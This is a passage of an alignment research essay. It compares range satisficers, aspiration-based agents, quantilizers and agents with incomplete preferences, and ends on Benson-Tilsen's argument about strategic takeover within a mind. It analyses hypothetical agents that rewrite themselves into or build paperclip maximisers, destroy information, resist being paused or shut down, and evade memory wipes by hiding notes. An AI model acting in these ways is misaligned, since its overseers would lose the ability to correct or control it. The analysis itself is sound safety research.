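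Waiting also works only if the agent accepts the result of its coin toss. Once the coin has selected 10, the expected utility is 10, which is outside the range, so the agent would prefer to toss again. *Existence and Dynamic Consistency of Nash Equilibrium with Non-expected Utility Preferences* (Dekel, Safra and Segal, 1991) discusses a similar case from the economist Mark Machina, in which someone is indifferent between two gambles but would rather let a coin decide. After the toss, this person seems to have the same reason to toss again. Machina's answer was that people should keep taking into account the risks they have already borne. On this view, the agent would still count the 0 it might have received and would accept the 10. Other economists reached different conclusions from different assumptions, including that only expected utility maximisers can be relied on to carry out their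 plans. Armstrong's agent needs a rule like Machina's, or a coin whose result takes effect before the agent can reconsider.

A small change to the utilities can make waiting unacceptable. Suppose the actions are worth 0, 4 and 11. The two intransitive policies still have an expected utility of 15/3 = 5, and the other six have expected utilities of 1.33, 2.67, 3.67, 6.33, 7.33 and 8.67, so the same two are the only acceptable pure policies. But if the draw removes the action worth 11, the agent has to choose between 0 and 4. The range excludes 4, so neither action is acceptable, nor is any coin toss between them. Every option scores 0, and the agent needs a tie-breaking rule to choose.

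Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin in that situation, for an expected utility of 2. It can still get an expected utility of 5 from each of the other two pairs, by choosing 11 over 4 with probability 1/7 and 11 over 0 with probability 5/11. Before the draw, its expected utility is (2 + 5 + 5)/3 = 4, which is just outside the range. It therefore wants to bind itself before it learns which pair remains, for example by becoming an agent that takes 4 over 0, 11 over 4, and 0 over 11. If it were instead certain to take 4 over 0, its expected utility would be (4 + 5 + 5)/3 = 4.67, and it could safely wait. Armstrong's statement that the agent would want to modify itself therefore depends on the agent's tie-breaking rule.

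After binding itself this way, the agent no longer keeps expected utility within the range at each choice. If the draw removes 0, it takes 11, although the upper limit is 6. It has not become a maximiser of U either, because in another case it takes 0 over 11. In the discussion, Armstrong called the design "highly unstable" and expected it to usually change into something else very quickly. Refusing to become a maximiser is therefore different from remaining the same kind of agent. A range agent may rewrite itself at the first opportunity without ever maximising U, and a paperclip maximiser can have a stable goal.

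The agent binds itself for the same reason Sally does in the game show, and like her, it would not need to if it were updateless. Later designs, such as the one in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024), pass suitable targets from one step to the next.

### Two random numbers

Armstrong also described a doubly bounded satisficer, which tries to keep E(U) between two bounds, q and r. If every policy leads to a known utility, the agent can become a maximiser of a function that is 1 when U is between the bounds and 0 elsewhere. Uncertainty makes the agent's behaviour harder to describe.

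Suppose a machine draws two numbers between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The agent sees both and chooses one, which becomes its utility U. Choosing at random gives an average of 1/2, and always choosing the higher number gives 2/3. If the bounds on expected utility are just below and just above 2/3, the agent has to maximise U or nearly maximise it, so an upper limit does not always rule out maximising.

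If the bounds lie just on either side of 1/2, the agent can choose at random. It can also become the maximiser that prefers numbers between the bounds, provided it breaks ties randomly, because its average is then still 1/2. The numbers rarely fall between such narrow bounds, so the tie-breaking rule determines almost every choice. If the maximiser breaks ties by taking the higher number, its average rises to about 2/3.

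A third policy takes the higher number when both exceed 1/2, and otherwise chooses at random. There are three cases:

- Both numbers exceed 1/2, with probability 1/4. The higher one averages 5/6.
- One number exceeds 1/2 and the other does not, with probability 1/2. A random choice averages 1/2.
- Neither number exceeds 1/2, with probability 1/4. A random choice averages 1/4.

The overall average is:

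¼ × 5/6 + ½ × ½ + ¼ × ¼ = 25/48

Armstrong gave the average as 19/48 because he used 1/3 instead of 5/6 in the first case. The figure of 1/3 is too low, since the higher of two numbers drawn between 1/2 and 1 must average at least 1/2. His conclusion still holds if we move the bounds to just below and just above the correct average, 25/48. They must be less than 1/48 away from it to exclude choosing at random, which averages 24/48.

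The policy then meets the agent's target, but no utility function over the outcomes explains it. The policy tosses a coin between 0.3 and 0.6, and also between 0.3 and 0.9, so a utility function that explained these choices would have to value all three equally. But the policy always takes 0.9 over 0.6.

### Avoiding information

An expected utility maximiser never expects to lose by receiving free information, provided the information affects nothing except its beliefs. An agent that wants E(U) between 4 and 6 can lose by it. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin. On tails the agent gets ten paperclips, and on heads it gets either none or five, whichever it has chosen. If it chooses before seeing the coin, it chooses none, because its expected total is then ½ × 0 + ½ × 10 = 5. Choosing five would give ½ × 5 + ½ × 10 = 7.5, which is above its range. But if it sees heads before choosing, it takes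 five, because five is within its range and none is not. Before the toss, it can foresee that looking first would give an expected total of 7.5, so it prefers not to look.

The example follows a general construction from Wakker's *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information* (1988). Wakker showed that an agent that can compare any two lotteries and ranks them transitively will decline free information in some situation if it violates the independence axiom. The range agent meets these conditions because it ranks whole lotteries by f(E(U)), even though its choices between outcomes can be intransitive. Wakker took the result as an argument for independence. The result assumes that the agent cannot fix its later choice in advance. If the range agent could first rewrite itself to choose no paperclips on heads, looking at the coin would do no harm. As Armstrong pointed out, an agent that can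 rewrite itself beforehand never has a reason to avoid information, because it can make its successor ignore that information.

*The value of perfect information in nonlinear utility theory*, a reply to Wakker, showed that perfect information never harms an agent that satisfies a weak dominance axiom. A natural principle of this kind is that one option is at least as good as another if its result is at least as good in every case. The range agent violates that principle. It ranks five paperclips above none when it compares them separately, and the result on tails is the same either way, but before the toss it prefers to choose none.

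The agent may even want to destroy information. In the example with utilities of 0, 4 and 11, suppose it cannot rewrite its code but can delete the record of which action has which utility. Its successor will see two unmarked actions, each with an expected utility of 5, and may choose between them at random. The agent's expected utility before the draw is 5, so deleting the record solves its problem.

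Commenters asked whether the agent might also manipulate its own beliefs, perhaps by learning to trust a slanted news source. Armstrong replied that the agent has to make this decision before it acquires the bias, using its current, unbiased estimate of the consequences. Deceiving itself therefore does not help it get around the range, unless its designers also require its future estimates to stay within limits.

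With that further requirement, the agent can affect how widely its estimates vary. Armstrong imagined an agent that wants its probability for some claim to be between 0.4 and 0.6, and a video that would show whether the claim is true. If the agent's probability is already 0.5, it should not watch. If it is 0.3, the agent could ask an unreliable person to watch and give a vague account, which might raise its probability to 0.5 one time in five and lower it to 0.25 otherwise. The average is still 0.3, as the rules of probability require, but the agent now has a chance of reaching its range. Like a satisficer required to stay above its threshold, such an agent might switch itself off once its estimate was within the range. Another commenter wondered whether this would be an advantage in a system meant to limit itself.

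### Extreme plans combined with waste

A range is attractive because it seems to exclude extreme plans, which a satisficer allows but does not prefer. A reader objected that the agent might still gather intelligence and resources without limit to become more certain of staying within its range. Armstrong answered that, like a satisficer, the agent can settle for a 90 per cent chance of success, although its criterion does not forbid gathering the resources either.

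The range also doesn't exclude an extreme plan combined with enough waste. Suppose the workshop agent has a range of 9 to 11 paperclips, and a paperclip maximiser would certainly take over the town and make a million. Building that maximiser outright would exceed the limit. But the agent could build it with a probability of one in 100,000 and otherwise do nothing, since 0.00001 × 1,000,000 = 10. It could also build the maximiser, let it run, and arrange for a furnace to melt all but ten of the paperclips. Both plans have an expected total of ten paperclips, so they are as acceptable to the agent as making ten in the ordinary way. Armstrong concluded that the range agent "isn't really any better" than a satisficer in this respect.

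One commenter suggested limiting the variance as well as the expected utility. Variance measures how widely results are spread around their average. The lottery has a variance of about ten million, so a modest limit would exclude it. The plan with the furnace always leaves exactly ten paperclips, so its variance is zero and it would still be acceptable, even though the maximiser takes over the town.

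## Aspirations, random choice among good options, and incomplete preferences

Armstrong's range agent may have to bind itself in advance because its range stays the same whatever happens. An agent that adjusts its target after each event can avoid this problem. SatisfIA, a project led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, designs agents of this kind. Each has an aspiration, a constraint on what it should bring about, such as keeping global warming between zero and two degrees without reducing economic output. Unlike a satisficer's utility, the quantities in an aspiration are not assumed to be better when they are higher.

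### Splitting a target among later states

In the simplest design, the aspiration is an exact value for the expected total of some quantity. An agent could always achieve this value by choosing at random, with suitable probabilities, between maximising the quantity and minimising it. But SatisfIA points out that an agent tasked with restoring the average temperature of the pre-industrial climate might then randomise between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect.

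The algorithm in *Aspiration-based Designs 2: Formal Framework, Basic Algorithm* avoids this. The agent first works out a floor and a ceiling for every state, which are the lowest and highest expected totals it could still achieve from there. It does the same for every action. It then repeats three steps:

1. It picks two candidate actions and gives each a target as close to its current target as that action's floor and ceiling allow. One target must be at or below the current one, and the other at or above it.
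2. It chooses between the two with a coin weighted so that their targets average out to the current one.
3. When it sees which state the action has led to, it sets a new target at the same relative position between that state's floor and ceiling.

If λ is the relative position of the action's target, the last step is:

λ = (action's target − action's floor) / (action's ceiling − action's floor)

new target = state's floor + λ × (state's ceiling − state's floor)

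Suppose an agent at home wants an expected 2.5 apples. At the market it can buy three or six. Walking there always succeeds, so its floor is 3 and its ceiling is 6. Public transport arrives in time with probability 2/3, and otherwise the agent comes home with nothing, so its floor is 2 and its ceiling is 4. Staying at home yields no apples.

If the agent considers walking and staying at home, the targets for those options are 3 and 0. It walks with probability 5/6 and buys three apples, for an average of 2.5. If it considers public transport, it doesn't need to randomise, because 2.5 lies between 2 and 4. The target is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, so λ is 0.25. If the agent reaches the market, its new target is 3 + 0.25 × 3 = 3.75, and if it doesn't, its new target is 0. It reaches the market with probability 2/3, so the average is 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5.

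The method works because the floors of the states that might follow an action, counting anything gained on the way, average to the action's floor, and the ceilings average to its ceiling. The same is therefore true of the points a quarter of the way from floor to ceiling. Applying this argument backwards from the final states proves that the agent meets its target in expectation, provided that its model of the world is correct, the target is achievable at the start, and no state can occur twice.

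This agent can keep its original design in both Sally's game show and Armstrong's example of three actions worth 0, 4 and 11. In the game show, the floor before the toss is 8.5 paperclips and the ceiling is 9. A target of 9 is at the ceiling, so after a win the target moves to that state's ceiling, which is 10, and the agent declines the nine. In Armstrong's example, a target of 5 is halfway between the floor of 4/3 and the ceiling of 26/3. After the draw, the agent aims for the halfway point of whichever pair remains, which is 2, 7.5 or 5.5, and these average 5.

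The guarantee covers only the average. Suppose an agent can buy zero or one apple on each of two days and wants one in total. One variant of the algorithm rescales the targets of actions as well as those of states, and it tosses a coin on both days. It ends up with no apples a quarter of the time and two apples another quarter of the time. The basic algorithm avoids this by keeping each action's target as close as it can to the current target. If it buys nothing on the first day, it buys one apple on the second.

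### Intervals and several quantities

An exact target still requires unusually precise behaviour, so later versions accept any expected total within an interval. A satisficer is the special case in which the interval extends to the ceiling, but it may not remain a satisficer. Suppose the workshop will receive enough wire for twenty paperclips if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. Before the toss, the ceiling is an expected total of 10, so a satisficer that accepts an expected total of at least eight has the interval 8 to 10. The method in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* shifts this interval to match the new state without widening it. After heads, the agent aims for 17 to 19 paperclips, although it could make 20, so it no longer accepts maximising.

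The same paper extends the method to several quantities at once. A shopper, for example, might aspire to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. If the workshop's aspiration concerns paperclips and electricity, the agent finds three reference policies and plots each policy's expected totals as a point. It can reach any point in the triangle between them by mixing the three policies. In each new state, the same policies form a new triangle, and the agent moves its target region to the corresponding place, shrinking the region if it does not fit.

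To choose an action, the agent picks one freely and adds others as counterweights. It gives the freely chosen action the highest probability the target allows. Preparing for a task takes time proportional to the number of possible transitions between states. There is no proven limit on the time needed to find suitable reference policies, but in random test environments the number of attempts grew roughly in proportion to the number of quantities.

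Designers can use this freedom to favour safer actions, but simple safety criteria can still lead to extreme ones. In an example from SatisfIA, an agent has a week to collect fourteen apples and can pick or eat at most six a day. If it tries to keep its target near the middle of what remains achievable, it picks six apples on each of the first two days. If it tries to keep each day's harvest moderate, it idles for four days, picks two, then has to pick six on each of the last two days. Combining the criteria gives six, four, two and one, which still begins with the most extreme action available. The criteria fail because they take only the next step into account. SatisfIA has proposed replacements that consider later steps too, and recommends using any such criterion to make safer actions more likely, without strictly optimising it.

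### Experiments and a change of direction

Aspirations are harder to meet for an agent that learns by trial and error than for a planner with a correct model. *Aspiration-based Q-Learning*, the account of a two-month internship under Heitzig, reports promising results when agents repeatedly chose among a few options with noisy rewards, but poor results in more complex settings. A maximiser can succeed with badly wrong reward estimates if it learns which action is best, but an aspiration-based learner needs accurate estimates because it uses them to calculate its next target. Early in training, the agents underestimated later rewards, so they began each episode by maximising, overshot their aspiration, and learned to avoid reward towards the end.

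A satisficing learner can also adjust its target from experience. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* examines the effect of this when the target is too high for the learner to settle on any option.

Heitzig's most recent work takes a different approach. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, describe an agent that promotes people's power to achieve whatever goals they might have. For each person, the agent estimates the probability C of attaining each possible goal g, discounted for delay, and combines the results:

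power = log₂ Σ C(g)²

The suggested exponent of 2 gives extra weight to reliability. Someone who can attain either of two goals for certain has a power of log₂ 2 = 1, while someone who has only an even chance of attaining whichever of four goals they choose has a power of log₂ (4 × ¼) = 0. The agent then combines power across people and over time, giving the most weight to the people with the least power.

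It maximises the resulting measure only softly. When the results of actions are certain, each action's probability is proportional to 2^(β × measure). With β = 1, an action that raises the measure by one is twice as likely as an action that leaves it unchanged, and with β = 10 it is 1,024 times as likely. Even soft maximisation fits poorly with SatisfIA's working hypothesis that no powerful system should aim to maximise any function of the state of the world. It also gives no protection against a successor that maximises strictly. If building a strict maximiser of the same measure would raise the measure further, that action becomes more probable.

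Heitzig and Potham argue that the objective gives the agent reasons to accept correction and avoid irreversible changes. An earlier version, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), which includes a learning experiment in a small grid world, is more cautious. It says the agent could learn to manipulate people's beliefs and sometimes refuse to be paused, but only where this would increase human power overall.

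### Whether an aspiration-based agent keeps its form

SatisfIA leaves this question open. It acknowledges in a footnote that an agent might get others to maximise on its behalf, links this to reflective stability, and says that a rule against it is beyond the project's scope. The project's models also treat the agent as separate from its environment, so they cannot represent an agent rewriting itself. SatisfIA does require designers to write the core decision algorithm by hand instead of letting it emerge from training. This makes the algorithm easier to check, but does not stop an agent that follows it from building a different algorithm.

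By the definitions used here, aspirations are reflectively consistent in the cases the guarantee covers. An agent with a target of ten paperclips can approve a successor with the same target and method, because that successor also makes ten on average. But like Armstrong's range agent, it can equally approve a paperclip maximiser with a furnace that melts the surplus. Aspirations are therefore not reflectively stable unless the safety criteria exclude such plans.

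One of the proposed criteria, disordering potential, measures how unpredictable the agent could make the world if it tried. It discourages the agent from putting itself in a position to cause chaos. But an agent that hands control to a maximiser may be less able to cause chaos afterwards, because the maximiser would prevent it, so a criterion that counts only what the agent itself could do might favour the handover.

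### Quantilizers

Aspiration-based agents use randomness to hit a target. In 2015, the AI alignment researcher Jessica Taylor proposed that an agent use randomness to avoid plans that are extreme in unforeseen ways. Her quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which gives each option a probability before the agent considers utility. This distribution might describe the plans that ordinary workshop employees would propose. The quantilizer ranks the options by expected utility and draws at random from the top fraction q, keeping the options' relative probabilities. If options tie at the cut-off, the version in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* divides the remaining probability among them in proportion to the base distribution.

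Suppose the employees have ten equally likely plans, which make one, two, three and so on up to ten paperclips:

| q | Plans the quantilizer draws from | Average paperclips | Largest possible increase in expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All ten | 5.5 | None |
| 0.5 | The best five | 8 | 2 times |
| 0.2 | The best two | 9.5 | 5 times |
| 0.1 | The best one | 10 | 10 times |

The last column follows from a short calculation. Let P(x) be the probability of option x under the base distribution and Q(x) its probability under the quantilizer. Within the top fraction, the quantilizer multiplies each probability by 1/q, so that they again add up to 1. It gives every other option a probability of zero, and an option that straddles the cut-off falls in between. For every option:

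Q(x) ≤ P(x) / q

Now let c(x) be any cost that is never negative, including costs the designers have not thought of. Multiplying both sides by c(x) and adding up over all options gives:

Σ Q(x) c(x) ≤ (1/q) × Σ P(x) c(x)

The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. Suppose one employee plan in 10,000 makes an enormous number of paperclips by wrecking the town's power supply, which does 5,000 units of harm. This plan adds 0.5 units to the base distribution's expected harm. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses the plan with probability at most 1 in 1,000, so the plan adds at most 5 units to its expected harm. A maximiser chooses the plan every time and does 5,000 units of harm.

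No other method with this protection against every possible cost gives higher expected utility than a quantilizer. Protection against a cost that falls only on option x requires Q(x) ≤ P(x)/q, so protection against all costs requires this limit for every option. Expected utility within these limits is highest when the best option gets as much probability as its limit allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1, which is how a quantilizer assigns them.

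The bound weakens quickly if the agent quantilizes each step separately. After ten steps with q = 0.1, a harmful sequence could be up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the base distribution. The agent could instead draw a single policy for the whole task, which keeps the factor at ten. But the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states, which SatisfIA gives as one reason simple quantilization over policies soon becomes impractical.

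The protection also depends on the base distribution. In the example with three playing cards, a quantilizer that starts from equal probabilities and has q = 2/3 draws evenly from the best two cards, so it behaves exactly like the satisficer with a threshold of 3 and favours the pair just as often. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* accordingly covers quantilizers that start from a uniform distribution over outcomes. A base distribution that copies cautious people could give a very different result, because it need not make every outcome equally likely.

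### Whether a quantilizer would build a maximiser

A plan to build a paperclip maximiser normally has a very high expected number of paperclips, so it falls within the top fraction. Unless the base distribution gives such plans a probability of zero, the quantilizer can choose one, so quantilizing is not reflectively stable. But quantilizing, unlike satisficing, limits how often this happens. If plans that build a maximiser have a total probability of r under the base distribution and outrank all the others, the quantilizer chooses one with probability r/q, or with certainty if r is at least q.

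With r = 10⁻⁹ and q = 0.1, the chance of choosing a plan that builds a maximiser is one in 100 million per choice. Over ten million independent choices, the chance of doing so at least once is about 10 per cent, and once may be enough to end quantilizing for good, because a maximiser would build only maximisers. Suppose instead that the base distribution comes from programmers who often write optimising software, and 200 of 1,000 equally likely plans would build a maximiser. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 draws from the best 100 plans, all of which build one. It approves no plan that leaves its code alone, so in this case quantilizing is not even reflectively consistent.

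Other rewrites can also rank highly. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 usually produces more paperclips in expectation than one with q = 0.1, so a plan to lower q is likely to rank near the top if the base distribution includes it.

Unlike the limit on the car-painting satisficer's paint, the bound still holds after any rewrite, provided the cost of a plan includes everything the agent's successors do. But the bound can then be very weak. If building a maximiser has a cost of 10¹² and a base probability of 10⁻⁹, the base distribution already has an expected cost of 1,000, and the quantilizer's could reach 10,000. Designers therefore need a base distribution in which plans to build powerful successors are extremely rare, and they must be able to identify those plans.

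### Preferences with gaps

Satisficers, aspiration-based agents and quantilizers can compare any two expected totals. An agent with incomplete preferences violates the completeness axiom, because for some pairs of options it neither prefers one nor regards them as equally good.

Suppose the workshop agent cares about both paperclips and staples but has no exchange rate between them. It prefers one option to another only if the option is better in one respect and no worse in the other, so it has no preference between nine paperclips and nine staples. If it were indifferent between them, it would prefer ten paperclips to nine staples, but it has no preference there either.

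An agent with incomplete preferences can choose any option as long as no other available option is better. This often leaves it many options, but it does not make its plans mild. The agent may accept turning the town into either paperclips or staples, but reject making nine paperclips and nine staples because many other plans are better.

### The money pump

Coherence arguments are meant to show that an agent must satisfy the axioms of expected utility or accept avoidable losses. They often use a money pump, a series of trades that the agent accepts one at a time and that leaves it worse off. The agent that lost wire by trading in a circle was caught in a money pump. It preferred making each trade to refusing it, so it had no reason to refuse any.

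The pump for incomplete preferences needs only two trades. The agent starts with nine paperclips. A trader offers nine staples for them, and the agent may accept, since it does not prefer the paperclips. The trader then offers eight paperclips for the staples, and the agent may accept again. It has lost a paperclip and gained nothing:

9 paperclips → 9 staples → 8 paperclips

The agent could have avoided the loss by ranking nine staples against both amounts of paperclips. If it preferred the staples to nine paperclips, it would have refused the second trade, and if it preferred eight paperclips to the staples, it would have refused the first. Defenders of the argument conclude that a capable agent will fill the gaps in its preferences.

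However, the agent can refuse either trade, so this pump does not force it to lose anything. In *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed a policy that prevents the loss, under which the agent never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down. After trading nine paperclips for the staples, the agent keeps the staples rather than accept eight paperclips, and its preferences remain incomplete. Thornley also objected that the theorems usually cited for coherence assume completeness and so cannot establish it. The philosopher Adam Bales likewise concluded, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), that the need to avoid exploitation does not show that advanced AI systems will act as expected utility maximisers.

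A drawback of this reply is that, under the policy, whether the agent accepts eight paperclips for its staples depends on how it got them. Some philosophers hold that a rational choice should depend only on what can still happen, because past options are gone. If they are right, the policy is irrational even though it works. Still, an agent that wants to keep its paperclips seems to have a good enough reason to adopt the policy, because it works.

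Another worry is that the policy indirectly fills the gaps in the agent's preferences. An agent that has turned down many options must avoid everything worse than any of them, so its later choices may look increasingly like those of an agent with a complete ranking. Sami Petersen called this "trammelling" and examined it in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), which gives a formal rule for agents that plan through a series of choices. The effect is small in the two-trade example, where the policy excludes only the eight paperclips and the agent can still end up with nine paperclips or nine staples.

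### Whether the gaps survive self-modification

Suppose the agent knows that both trades are coming and can choose a successor before they are offered. One candidate has no policy about past options and tosses a fair coin at each offer. It keeps the nine paperclips half the time, ends with nine staples a quarter of the time, and ends with eight paperclips the other quarter. It averages 6.5 paperclips and 2.25 staples. Another candidate follows Thornley's policy and makes the first trade with probability 1/4. It averages 6.75 paperclips and the same 2.25 staples. The agent prefers this candidate, so it rejects the coin-tosser when both are available.

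The agent can therefore approve a successor that follows this policy. But a successor that maximises twice the number of paperclips plus the number of staples also avoids the loss. It keeps its nine paperclips, and no other candidate gets more of one item without getting fewer of the other, so the agent permits this successor too. In this example, incomplete preferences are reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable.

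The policy also needs careful wording to govern the choice of successors. Suppose the agent has already traded its paperclips for staples and considers building a successor that will toss a coin to decide whether to accept the eight paperclips. The successor's expected holdings are four paperclips and 4.5 staples. These holdings are not worse than the nine paperclips the agent turned down, because they include some staples. A policy that compares only expected totals therefore permits the successor, which completes the pump half the time. To prevent this, the agent would have to apply the policy to every outcome its successor might bring about and give the successor its record of the options it has refused.

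Uncertainty creates a stronger pressure to fill the gaps. Suppose someone will toss a fair coin and then offer the agent a trade. After heads, it can give up one staple for ten paperclips. After tails, it can give up one paperclip for ten staples. Once the coin has landed, the agent has no preference about the trade on offer and may refuse it. Before the toss, its four plans compare as follows:

| Plan | Expected change in paperclips | Expected change in staples |
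|---|---|---|
| Refuse both trades | 0 | 0 |
| Accept only after heads | +5 | −0.5 |
| Accept only after tails | −0.5 | +5 |
| Accept both trades | +4.5 | +4.5 |

Accepting both trades is better on each count than refusing both. If the agent expects to refuse whatever trade comes up, it has a reason to bind itself to accept. Thornley's policy does not help if the agent applies it one trade at a time, because refusing a trade never leaves it with something worse than what it turned down. John Wentworth and David Lorell argued in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that opportunities of this kind give an agent with incomplete preferences a reason to commit to trades that complete its preferences.

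After binding itself to accept both trades, the agent behaves like a maximiser of a weighted sum of paperclips and staples. If w is the weight on paperclips and 1 − w the weight on staples, accepting both is optimal for any w between 1/11 and 10/11. More generally, when an agent can randomise among its plans, any plan that no other plan beats maximises some weighted sum of this kind. The agent can still choose its weights freely, since accepting only after heads is also a plan that no other plan beats. Each further commitment may narrow the range of weights that fit its behaviour.

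As with Sally, the agent does not have to rewrite itself if it chooses whole plans and sticks to them. It can keep the gaps in its preferences and avoid the plan of refusing both trades. Whether it has then completed its preferences depends partly on how "completed" is defined. Its behaviour in this one episode fits a complete ranking. But in a second, identical episode it could choose a plan that fits only a different set of weights, which a maximiser with fixed weights would never do.

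Thornley defends incomplete preferences because they might keep an agent willing to be switched off. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), he proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of events that last equally long. Suppose people may switch off the workshop agent at noon, when it will have made nine paperclips, or at six, when it will have made forty. The agent has no preference between these outcomes. It could spend one paperclip's worth of wire to make the early shutdown less likely, but it would then have eight paperclips instead of nine if shut down at noon, and thirty-nine instead of forty if shut down at six. It is worse off either way, so it does not spend the wire.

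Thornley and several colleagues tested a related idea in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2024). They trained simple agents in small grid worlds with a reward that shrank each time an agent repeated an episode length. The agents learned to vary the length at random while still collecting rewards effectively within each length. They had no opportunity to build a successor.

The agent's preferences would allow it to prevent the early shutdown if it could do so without making fewer paperclips. They would also allow it to build a successor that nobody can switch off, provided this used no wire and took no time away from making paperclips. Armstrong's indifferent agents have the same weakness.

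## Whether a mind that does not act strategically can be stable

The agents discussed so far all choose by comparing outcomes, even if some settle for a good enough outcome, choose at random or have gaps in their preferences. A more radical alternative is a mind that understands a great deal and makes many goals achievable, but does not push the world towards any of them. Such a mind would not act strategically, where acting strategically means choosing actions in any available domain to push the long-term future towards a particular outcome.

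The alignment researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who posts as TsviBT, tried to define the idea in *possibilizing vs actualizing* (2022) by contrasting making something possible for an agent with bringing it about. For example, people who race to solve Rubik's cubes study the cube, put it down and work out their moves before turning anything. Someone designing a complicated house looks at the site, then goes away to think and draw. Suppose the workshop has a design program of this kind. If the manager wants a faster way to make paperclips or staples, the program produces a working plan for either. It doesn't order wire, run machines or favour one plan over the other.

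Benson-Tilsen suggested several ways to distinguish making something possible from bringing it about. One is that making something possible brings many different outcomes closer, while bringing it about favours only a few. For example, understanding how glass bends light of different colours helps with every lens design, but grinding a lens produces only that lens. He also thought bringing something about may be harder to undo.

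He was not sure that the distinction between understanding and agency is real. A hammer makes it possible to build a house, but somebody has to forge the hammer, and new knowledge often requires experiments, which also change the world. New understanding might bring new agency, so a mind that kept gaining understanding might gain agency too. The effect of any one part also depends on what the rest of the mind does with it, so designers could not ensure that a mind is harmless by checking its parts separately.

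Designers would not get this mind by giving an agent the goal of making things possible for people. Heitzig and Potham's agent promotes people's power to achieve their own goals, so it pushes the world towards states in which people have more power, which the design program does not aim to do.

### How strategic behaviour could spread

In 2023 Benson-Tilsen argued that such a mind might not last even if someone could build it. His argument has five premises:

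- The parts of the mind together make many difficult goals achievable, but they do not push strongly for any goal.
- One part begins to act strategically.
- This part can use the others for its own ends, because their abilities serve many goals equally well. Each part it recruits makes it better at recruiting more.
- The other parts do not resist, because resisting would itself be a strong push towards an outcome.
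- A mind that could notice and suppress the strategic part would have to understand the many ways in which that part might gain control. This understanding would make the knowledge needed for a takeover more available inside the mind.

He compared the mind to a forest in which dry wood builds up until a spark sets it alight. On this view, a mind with more unused ability is in more danger, because a strategic part would have more ability to use.

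Suppose the design program includes a scheduler that keeps the machines busy, and the scheduler starts planning ten years ahead instead of one day. It can query the part that designs machines and the part that predicts what the manager will approve, so it doesn't need its own knowledge of engineering or psychology. Both parts return useful answers because neither checks what the answers will be used for.

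Benson-Tilsen called the argument far from watertight and hoped its conclusion was false. The second premise is the least supported, because the argument does not explain why a part would begin to act strategically. The argument therefore shows at most that a non-strategic mind would be fragile if one of its parts began to do so, and leaves open how often that would happen.

### Objections and replies

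A commenter thought the argument might wrongly assume that what is true of a whole is true of its parts. The mind as a whole makes goals achievable and does not push, but a given part may do neither, or may push hard against a newcomer.

Benson-Tilsen replied that the argument relies on an unstated premise, not a fallacy. A car presumably has parts that store and convert energy, and someone could take those parts out and use them elsewhere. A capable mind probably has usable parts too. He conceded that a mind might instead be a tangle with no separable parts, which a newcomer could use only through its normal interface. He thought that minds tend strongly towards separable, explicit parts, but accepted that his reason for the premise would fail if they do not.

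His reply addresses whether a strategic part could use the others, but not whether some of them might resist it. Suppose the workshop's mind has one part that favours paperclips and another that favours staples, and the two are evenly matched. The mind as a whole pushes for neither, yet both parts would resist a third that wanted all the wire for pins. This would stop some takeovers, but the mind would already contain parts with aims of their own, and it would stay neutral only while they remained evenly matched.

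Another reader asked for the mechanism and guessed that a part with goals would only need to connect two other parts to become an agent that acts on the world. Benson-Tilsen agreed that this was basically what he had in mind, but with many more parts. He also gave an example, but said it was not meant to be realistic and did not make clear what properties the strategic part has. Unless we know those properties, we cannot tell whether such a part is likely to arise in a given system or how a designer would detect it.

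Readers also suggested precedents, such as office politics spreading through a university, a virus gaining access to one computer after another, and an aimless student adopting an ambitious ideology. Benson-Tilsen thought the student was a poor match because people who take up a cause usually pursue it through a narrow set of activities. The process he had in mind would have unlimited ambition and could use any means it could learn about. He added that empires harm their subjects and that social movements can leave their members unable to think for themselves. If a takeover usually damages the abilities it depends on, it may stall before it controls the whole mind.

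The fifth premise is weaker if the safeguard is crude. Engineers could wipe the scheduler's memory every night, which would interrupt most ten-year plans without requiring the design program to understand any of them. The engineers would need to understand the danger, but they could keep that knowledge where the scheduler can't reach it. A capable scheduler might still keep notes elsewhere, so this protection depends on how well the engineers know the system.

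Benson-Tilsen himself suggested an exception. Minds selected for creativity may have to stay open to new ideas, and therefore to new agency. A strategic part that gained control would try to shut out any later rival, so selection for openness would also favour minds that prevent such takeovers. This is plausible if the selection lasts long enough for takeovers to occur and do visible damage. If a part takes control only after selection has ended, nothing has prepared the mind to prevent it. An open mind also admits more new parts, any of which might act strategically.

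### Stability without safety from takeover

Reflective stability does not protect a mind against a takeover by one of its parts, because the mind never approved that change. If the design program approved only non-strategic successors, being non-strategic would be reflectively stable by definition, but the program could still lose control to its scheduler.

The program could plausibly meet the definition without acting strategically. It can decline to install a strategic replacement without trying to stop anyone else from building one. However, it would need a rule for recognising strategic successors, and that rule would be as hard to write as a definition of a maximiser. Building a strategic agent is one of the many goals the program makes achievable, so without such a rule it would have no reason to refuse if the manager asked it to become one.

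Minds with a fixed goal are also exposed to takeovers. A participant in a related discussion pointed out that an intelligent mind discovers things it did not expect, and that some of these discoveries might upset its goals. A company that hires brilliant young scientists often has to pay extra to make sure they do not disrupt its plans, and a powerful AI might have to make a similar effort to protect its goals, however well it can edit itself. But a fixed goal gives a mind a motive to make that effort, which a mind that pushes for nothing lacks.

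### Why an advanced mind would have one fixed goal

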